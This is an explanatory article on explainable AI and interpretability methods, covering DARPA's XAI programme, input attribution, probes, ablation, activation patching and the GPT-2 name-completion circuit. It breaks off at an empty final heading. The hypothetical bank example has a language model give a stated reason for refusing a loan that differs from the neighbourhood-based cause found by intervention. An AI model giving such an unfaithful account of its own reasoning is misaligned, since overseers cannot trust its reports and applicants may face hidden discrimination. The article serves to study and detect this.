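# The aim of explainable AI: tracing which activations cause a network's outputs, and how far current methods fall short

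## What does explainable AI set out to do?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or explainable AI, is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules by which a modern system recognises a tumour or drafts a contract. Engineers choose a structure, called a neural network, and an automatic procedure uses a very large number of examples to adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people specify how the network learns but not what it learns.

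*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that explainability and interpretability have no universally accepted definitions. It draws a rough distinction in which explainability concerns why a system gave an output and interpretability concerns how the system works internally. In practice the two overlap, because a good explanation of an output is often a description of how the network computed it.

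### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is arithmetic arranged in steps. Take two switches that control one stairwell lamp, where the lamp should be lit when exactly one switch is on. Call the switches x₁ and x₂, and let each be 0 (off) or 1 (on). A small network can do the job by first computing two intermediate numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is y = h₁ − 2h₂, where 1 means "lit" and 0 means "dark". With both switches on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

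The multipliers in these formulas, such as the −2, are the network's weights, and the constant −1 is a bias. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training sets these parameters, and they then stay fixed for every input. The numbers h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes again for each input. A layer is a group of these computations done at the same step, so this network has one hidden layer with two units, or neurons, followed by an output.

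Another network can produce the same outputs differently. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is h₁ + h₂. This network computes the absolute difference between the switches, while the first counts the switches that are on and subtracts twice any excess over one.

| Switches | Counting network: h₁, h₂ | Output | Difference network: h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
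| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone who tried all four ordinary settings could not tell the networks apart. But if dimmers replace the switches and both are set halfway, one network lights the lamp and the other does not. Barez and colleagues make the same point about full-sized models. Two models can match on every test even though one relies on something robust and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions, which is a large part of the case for looking inside them.

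### From text to scores

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that predicts how a text continues. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most later work uses. At each token's position there is a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding. Every layer takes the list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Its attention part carries information from one token's position to another's, which is how the word "it" can pick up information from a noun ten words earlier. Its other part, the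 multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and does the same sort of arithmetic as the lamp network, with thousands of units in place of two. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer comes to this:

after attention = old stream + attention(old stream)

new stream = after attention + MLP(after attention)

After the last layer, a multiplication turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, the program picks the next token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text.

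A transformer with no layers shows what the layers are for. Its embedding goes straight to the logits, so the prediction can depend only on the current token. Such a model can learn very little beyond which tokens often follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Every layer adds to the stream, so the final list is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each part of the network contributed to a given logit. Not every new model fits this description exactly. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a design called Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses this design in its model Kimi K3, whose 93 layers are grouped into eight blocks according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

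### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

Kimi K3 also shows how much there is to read. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Recording only the list of numbers that enters each layer gives about 667,000 numbers per token, and roughly 700 billion for a prompt that fills the model's million-token limit. Moonshot publishes the weights, and in November 2026 it did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by parameter count according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, record every activation, and change any of them, which no neuroscientist has ever been able to do with a brain.

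The individual numbers are hard to interpret because they have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the residual stream, as one might rotate the axes of a graph, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, all the numbers in the stream would change but the model would behave exactly as before. So it is pointless to ask what the 4,000th number stands for. If the stream carries something a person could name, such as "this sentence is in French", it will generally be spread over many numbers, and nothing in the weights labels the combination. By contrast, the lamp network was readable because it fitted in three lines and its inputs had known meanings.

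Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logical rules and could print a trace of each step. Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that even these traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Someone also has to pick out the steps that matter for the question being asked.

### The questions DARPA wanted users to be able to answer

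Gunning and Aha described a programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. DARPA drew it up in 2015, announced it in 2016, and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for the first meeting with prospective contractors, listed six questions that users of an AI system could not then answer: Why did it do that? Why not something else? When does it succeed? When does it fail? When can I trust it? How do I correct an error?

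Gunning intended explanations for end users rather than engineers. Such a user might be an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to follow up, or an operator choosing missions for a drone. He wanted explanations to convey how a system would behave in future, but was more cautious about whether they should convey how to correct its mistakes. The slide on goals marks this second aim "(perhaps)", and the evaluation plan lists correction as "Extra Credit".

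DARPA funded three strategies. Some teams built models out of parts that people could already understand. Others modified deep networks (those with many layers) to make their internal features easier to explain. The remaining teams treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a simpler, approximate model to its inputs and outputs. All three strategies rested on the assumption that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain, with decision trees the easiest to explain and deep networks the most accurate. Gunning and Aha also mention training a second network to write explanations of the first without identifying the first network's features. These explanations might be fluent and helpful yet unrelated to what caused the first network's decision.

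*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by the programme's managers. The programme's teams ran user studies with some 12,700 participants, and Turek, its last manager, lists their findings in the talk *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred decisions that came with explanations. The explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough to need them, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

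In one study, researchers showed radiologists example scans that an algorithm had selected to teach them how a classifier detects a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the classifier's answers better than they could predict the condition itself. In other work, a technique that checked whether an image classifier was using the right parts of a picture raised the classifier's accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, which is evidence against the assumed trade-off.

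Other parts of the plan failed. The team studying the psychology of explanation was supposed to produce a computational model of it but produced only descriptive ones. The evaluators gave up on testing every team on the same problems, which made the methods harder to compare. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, since a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. They also concluded that the field still lacked established measures of whether an explanation works.

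That last gap matters more than the retrospective suggests. Most of the programme's measures assessed how an explanation affected a person's satisfaction, trust or task performance, and a false explanation can do well on all of these. The radiologists' result is stronger evidence because they had to predict what the classifier would do and could have been wrong. But even correct predictions don't show that the classifier works the way the examples suggested.

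### Inputs, internal causes and the model's own account

"Explain this output" can mean quite different things. Suppose a bank uses a language model to review loan applications, and the model recommends refusing one.

The applicant may want to know which inputs mattered. Some methods score each word of the application by its influence on the result, and they might score the postcode and a short employment history highest. These scores are useful to someone deciding what to change before applying again, but they do not show what the model did with those words. For example, when both switches are on in either lamp network, turning off either switch changes the output from 0 to 1. A method that removes inputs one at a time therefore gives identical results for both networks, even though their computations differ.

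An engineer at the bank may want to know which internal states caused the output. Perhaps the model used the postcode to compute a representation of the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, and this raised the logit for "refuse". Deleting the postcode from the form would not fix the problem if the model could compute the same representation from the name of a school. To establish that this representation affected the output, the engineer has to find the activations that encode it and alter them to see whether the recommendation changes, which is called an intervention.

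Somebody may also ask the model for its reason, and it may reply that the employment history was too short. The reply is easy to read and takes almost no effort to get. But it is a new output, which the model generates token by token as it did the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply describes the earlier computation. The same doubt applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

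All three answers can be correct, but they can also conflict. If the model gives employment history as its reason, but an intervention shows that the applicant's neighbourhood determined the decision, the bank learns that the model's explanations can be wrong and that its lending can depend on neighbourhood.

### How the search for internal causes became a field

Psychologists and computer scientists were already analysing the hidden units of small neural networks in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. But when machine learning took off, explaining an image classifier usually meant producing a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result.

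According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020. His group at OpenAI was studying how neurons in image models connect to one another, and he wanted to set this work apart from saliency maps, which were attracting more and more scepticism. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues compared interpreting these models to reverse engineering, in which a programmer who has only a program's machine code tries to recover source code that a person can read.

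The newcomers had largely overlooked language-processing researchers who had been studying the internals of language models since 2016, and some of those researchers complained that their methods were being rediscovered under new names. The label has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of it, from a strict one that requires causal claims to a loose one that covers all research on interpreting AI. Barez and colleagues stay close to the strict use. They require that the work study a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. By that standard, showing that a fact can be read from a model's activations is only a first step, because the model may not use it.

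Some researchers go further and want explanations to trace the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, a well-known early finding, are parts of the attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they locate the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and raise the score for "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this explains only one step. A complete path would also include how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern, and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction. Most early work in the field would fail that standard.

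### What a good explanation has to do

The mechanistic researchers Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whom *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) follows, count an explanation as valid if it is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, gives a step-by-step causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They don't require that anyone be able to use the explanation to fix a fault. DARPA's list of questions tentatively includes fixing faults, but an explanation could satisfy its users without naming a true cause. Together, the two lists give four requirements, and the counting network from the stairwell is simple enough to illustrate each one.

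An explanation should identify real causes. When both switches are on, forcing h₂ to zero raises the output from 0 to 2, so h₂ does keep the lamp dark. A third unit with the same formula as h₂, but a weight of zero on its connection to the output, would signal "both switches on" just as reliably, yet changing its activation would not affect the output. Someone who only observed the activations couldn't tell which of the two units keeps the lamp dark.

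An explanation should also cover enough of the computation to serve its purpose. "The lamp is dark because h₂ is active" is true when both switches are on, but it doesn't explain the case where both are off. However, an explanation as long as the computation would be no easier to follow than the computation itself. Researchers disagree about whether a full account of a large model is possible or necessary.

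An explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, because predictions about cases not used to construct it are the hardest to get right by luck. For example, "the lamp lights when exactly one switch is on" fits all four ordinary settings but gives no answer for two dimmers at halfway. "The network adds the inputs, then subtracts twice any excess over one" gives the right answer for the dimmers as well.

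It should also show what to change. Suppose the building's owner now wants the lamp lit whenever at least one switch is on. Someone who understands the counting network can see that changing the −2 to −1 is the only change needed.

In large models, research can meet some of these demands and not others. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can find a mechanism, confirm by intervention that it is a cause of a behaviour, and still fail to control that behaviour reliably, in part because other components may compensate for the one they altered. An intervention can also change a model's behaviour even when researchers have not identified how the model normally produces it.

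## How can one find out what caused an output?

Changing the −2 in the counting network to −1 gives a lamp that lights whenever at least one switch is on. For switch settings of zero or more, the altered network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Suppose both switches are on and the lamp is lit. Input attribution methods give each input, here each switch, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The standard methods give different scores even in this simple case.

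### Scoring the inputs

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a light's brightness is the sum of two switches, capped at 1. With both switches on, the sum is 2, so a slight change to either switch has no effect and both gradients are 0. This is correct for slight changes, but it would be odd to conclude that the switches have nothing to do with the light.

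Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this result by comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. For an image it might be an all-black picture, and for the lamp it is (0, 0). Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

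IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the lamp, the line runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Each switch has a gradient of 1 over the first half of the line, where the sum is below the cap, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and each switch moves a distance of 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

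Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same scores by a different calculation. Start from the baseline, set the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output rises at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The lamp's two switches have only two orderings. In each, the first switch raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each switch's average contribution is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee's popular method SHAP applies this calculation to AI models.

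One can also turn off a single switch and check the lamp. It stays lit whichever switch is off, so each switch scores 0 by this measure. The table adds a second function, min(x₁, x₂), with the same baseline.

| Method | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
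| Fall in output when one input goes to 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of slight changes from the present settings, removal measures the effect of losing one input, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the whole rise from the baseline among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used the second function to show that even these last two methods can differ. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because x₁, the smaller input, sets the output at every point on the line. Shapley values split the credit because neither input raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, but they objected to Shapley values on practical grounds. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which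 can be added in an astronomical number of orders, whereas integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

v(S) is also hard to define for real data. If a bank wants to know what its model would do without an applicant's income, it still has to give the model some value for income. It could use the incomes of other applicants at random, but this may produce impossible applicants, such as a retired nineteen-year-old. Or it could use incomes typical of people who share the applicant's other details, but then an input that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. The two choices generally agree only when the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them with the scores.

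### How well the scores hold up

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that it can be misleading to judge attribution methods for image classifiers by whether the highlighted pixels look sensible, as people had long done. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change once the learned weights are gone. In another test they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

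Plain gradients changed as they should when the weights were randomized, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced nearly the same picture of a bird with random weights as with trained ones. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their correlation with the original scores fell to about zero.

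Two follow-ups qualified these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures of multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different for an untrained network, so it passed. Its original failure therefore depended partly on the pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, but suggested that some results depend on how one randomises the weights. The tests remain useful for rejecting a method on a given task, but passing them shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is right.

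Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, made a more general criticism. It applies to any method that is complete and also linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to changes in one input near the present case, for example that raising it increases the output or that raising it decreases the output. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

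specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, so nobody can guarantee better than guessing.

With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a loan model gives 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income, so income scores +0.5. The output could still be rising at the applicant's income, or it could have peaked at a lower income and now be falling. The score is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to find out whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any number of inputs, provided the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models is flexible enough to curve outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks generally meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

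Because a theorem about the least favourable model might not matter for models that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied individual inputs to measure how each network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Querying the model many times with altered inputs was the dependable alternative. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculated that about 20,000 queries would detect a small dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

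*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) broadens the criticism and suggests ways around it. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be computing to a less complex set. Gradients fail this test when the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what happens a short distance away. They pass if one knows that the slope and curvature stay small. SHAP likewise fails for decision trees in general but passes for shallow ones. A developer could also make an explanation informative by vouching that it holds throughout a region around the case. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such additions would satisfy the right to explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

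*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. When inputs are correlated, no complete ranking of their importance can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. For example, if income and postcode carry much the same information, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. If the bank retrains and gets the second model instead of the first, a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them.

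Even a perfect attribution would not explain the computation, as with the two lamp networks. Sundararajan and colleagues imposed this limit by requiring that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores. Researchers have to look at activations to tell such networks apart.

### Reading activations with a probe

A common first step is to find where in the network a piece of information is available. Researchers record activations on many inputs and label each input for some property, such as whether the sentence has a plural subject. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present at that point in the network.

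A flexible probe may score well by learning the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the property being probed. To check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is called selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, partly because a sufficiently complex one can extract a property from noise.

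But even a good probe may be reading something that the network never uses, like the third unit in the lamp network, whose connection to the output had a weight of zero. Amnesic probing tries to close this gap by deleting the information and watching the output. If h is the activation and w is the direction along which the probe reads the property, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

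One test is to edit an activation to remove the information that a probe reads from it. If the activation is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, the edit gives (0, 4). A fall in performance suggests that the network was using what the edit removed, although the edit may have damaged other information too. If performance doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Knowing that the information is present may be enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, but a claim about causes needs an intervention.

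### Switching off and copying in

Ablation means switching off a component and measuring the effect on the output. As with missing inputs, researchers have to decide what "off" means. In the original counting network with both switches on, setting h₂ to zero raises the output from 0 to 2. Setting h₂ to 0.25, its average over the four ordinary switch settings, raises the output only to 1.5. Researchers can also replace h₂ with its value from another randomly chosen input, which is called resample ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported that setting components to zero gave noisy results in a language model, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's usual average.

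Activation patching asks more precisely which activations carry the difference between two prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
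2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let everything after that place recompute as usual.
4. See how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.

A convenient measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say it is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The usual score is

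(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

so the patch restored 75% of the difference. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this score to multiple-choice questions, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies it to models that read values off bar charts. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the whole gap and 0 means that it did nothing, but scores outside this range are possible too.

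A score of 75% does not mean that the component is three quarters of the cause. Suppose two internal units, a and b, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is min(a + b, 1), copying either unit's clean activation into the corrupted run restores 100% of the output, so the two scores add up to 200%. Yet copying either unit's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing. If the output is min(a, b), copying in one clean activation restores nothing, while copying in one corrupted activation reduces the output to 0. Copying in a clean activation therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who did only one of these experiments would overlook both units in one of the two networks.

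### Tracing a connection

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, so the result doesn't show which route mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. The attention part of a layer has several heads, each of which moves information between token positions in its own way. To test whether one head directly influences another, the researcher runs the original prompt, replaces the first head's output with its output from a different prompt, and keeps the other heads' outputs at their original values. This produces the input the second head would receive if only the first had changed. The researcher then runs the model again, gives the second head that input, lets everything after it recompute, and measures the effect on the logits.

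A large model has too many connections for anyone to test like this by hand. A program called ACDC automates the search by starting at the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those with little effect, but it needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates the effects from gradients. If M is the measure of the output and h is an activation, then

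effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

Two ordinary runs of the model give the activations, and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives all the gradients. Barez and colleagues note that this is enough to score every connection in the model.

This method assumes that the output responds linearly, so it can fail where the output flattens, as plain gradients did in the lamp example. Suppose the output is M = min(h, 1), where the activation h is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The true effect is 1. The gradient at the clean value is 0, which gives an estimate of 0, while the gradient at the corrupted value is 1, which gives an estimate of 2. Averaging the gradient along the line between the two values gives the correct effect, 0.5 × 2 = 1. A refinement called EAP-IG uses this averaging, which comes from integrated gradients. In a large network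 the estimate is not generally exact, so researchers still need to confirm the highest-scoring connections by patching them.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to know how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task suits patching because it has one right answer, one plausible wrong answer and a simple solution, which is to find the name that appears only once. The team generated over 100,000 examples from 15 sentence templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

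The researchers took replacement activations from prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed any repeated name. Working backwards from the output, they used path patching from each head to the logits and found three heads in the later layers that strongly favoured the right name. These heads, which they called name movers, attend mostly to that name's position and copy the name they find there. When the researchers simulated the heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

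The researchers next asked why the name movers copy "Mary" and not "John". By patching the paths into the name movers, they found four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These four heads rely on earlier heads that are active at the second "John" and register where the first one was. Some of the earlier heads detect the repetition directly. Others are induction heads, which would be expected to predict the next word but here help mark a position. By swapping names and positions separately, the researchers found that the position of the repeated name matters more than which name it is.

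The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, including some that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads limit the penalty when the model is wrong. To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.1, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They also found that each head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference under a suitable test.

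A circuit can pass that performance test and still be missing parts, as the units in min(a + b, 1) show. The team therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst sets found some for which their performance differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so components outside the circuit could contribute much of the model's performance. Optimising for performance alone would have favoured a worse explanation, a smaller circuit without the opposing and backup heads. It came even closer to the whole model's performance, within 0.1, but was less complete even when tested with random sets and whole groups.

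Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict what would make the model fail. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" to the middle of a prompt raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. This is good evidence because the prediction came from the mechanism, but it is not decisive. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on these prompts. They also left the MLPs almost entirely unexplained, even though the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

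### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied the right name. From ablation alone, the name movers would have seemed hardly to matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same phenomenon in whole attention layers. When the researchers knocked out one layer as a model recalled facts, another layer contributed more. This compensation seems to waste capacity, because nobody knocks out parts of a model in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

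Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates on ordinary text when one attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They compared this with how far the logit falls when they replace the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the model did better without the head than with it.

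Part of the explanation is surprisingly mundane. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, and D is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with nothing after it but this rescaling

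change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

With an original logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and D = −0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling has made up 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, without any change in the other components. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons cancel less, and the correct logit recovers.

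A small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant, because other components may compensate for its removal. Comparing the ablation effect with the component's direct effect can reveal this compensation, as can removing suspected backups at the same time. The result also depends on the type of ablation. In one head that Rushing and Nanda studied, on the tokens where it mattered most, zero ablation always reduced the LayerNorm divisor, while replacing the head's output with one from other text did so in 91% of cases.

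### States the network never reaches

Patching can also create activations that no input would produce. In the counting network, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1 when both switches are on, and h₁ is 0 when both are off. Copying that 0 into the first run gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the output becomes −2. Each value came from a real run, but no setting of the switches produces both together, so the result is little help in explaining how the lamp normally works.

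Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual numbers almost unavoidably produces unnatural activations. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The same happens for almost any shape if one tries enough patches. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three popular kinds of intervention, even where the model behaved as predicted.

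Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part of an activation, the rest of the computation is unaffected. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that is inactive on real inputs and happens to produce the expected answer, so the experiment would appear to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use. It could also change the model's behaviour in ways that the chosen test doesn't detect. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested, since one that leaves the output unchanged may still invalidate a claim about the layers between the altered activation and the output.

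To reduce this problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones while a program searches for the directions to patch. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without making the interventions less accurate, though they present it only as a first step. More simply, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) records normal activations for each component, measures how far a patched activation lies from them, and flags any that exceeds a distance of 2 and also has a sizeable effect on the output. Its reliability score is the share of components without a flag, and it warns users when the score drops below 0.7. These cut-offs need checking against runs without patches. If a component's activations have 64 independent dimensions and follow a bell curve in each, an ordinary activation already lies about 8 units from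 the average on this measure. A true cause would also be expected to have a large effect, so a flag is a reason to check a result again but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### The comparison decides what a patch can find

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters which name occurs twice, but both prompts still contain a repeated name. A component that detects repetition would have the same activation in both runs, so copying that activation across would change nothing. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues did not take their replacement averages from the original sentences. Those sentences all contain a repeated name, so the averages would have preserved the information they wanted to remove. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* even states that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

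The result also depends on how one measures the output. In the earlier example, a patch raised the logit difference from −2 to 2.5, which is 75% of the way to the clean value of 4. One could also measure the probability of "Mary" when only the two names are possible. That probability is 12% on the corrupted prompt, 92% after the patch and 98% on the clean prompt, which gives a restoration of 93%. The two percentages differ, even though the activations are the same, because probabilities flatten out near 100%, so the last part of the rise in the logit difference barely changes the probability.

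Answers several tokens long pose a further problem, because two numbers may begin with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* therefore scores complete answers by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and comparing the totals.

### Making the evidence stronger

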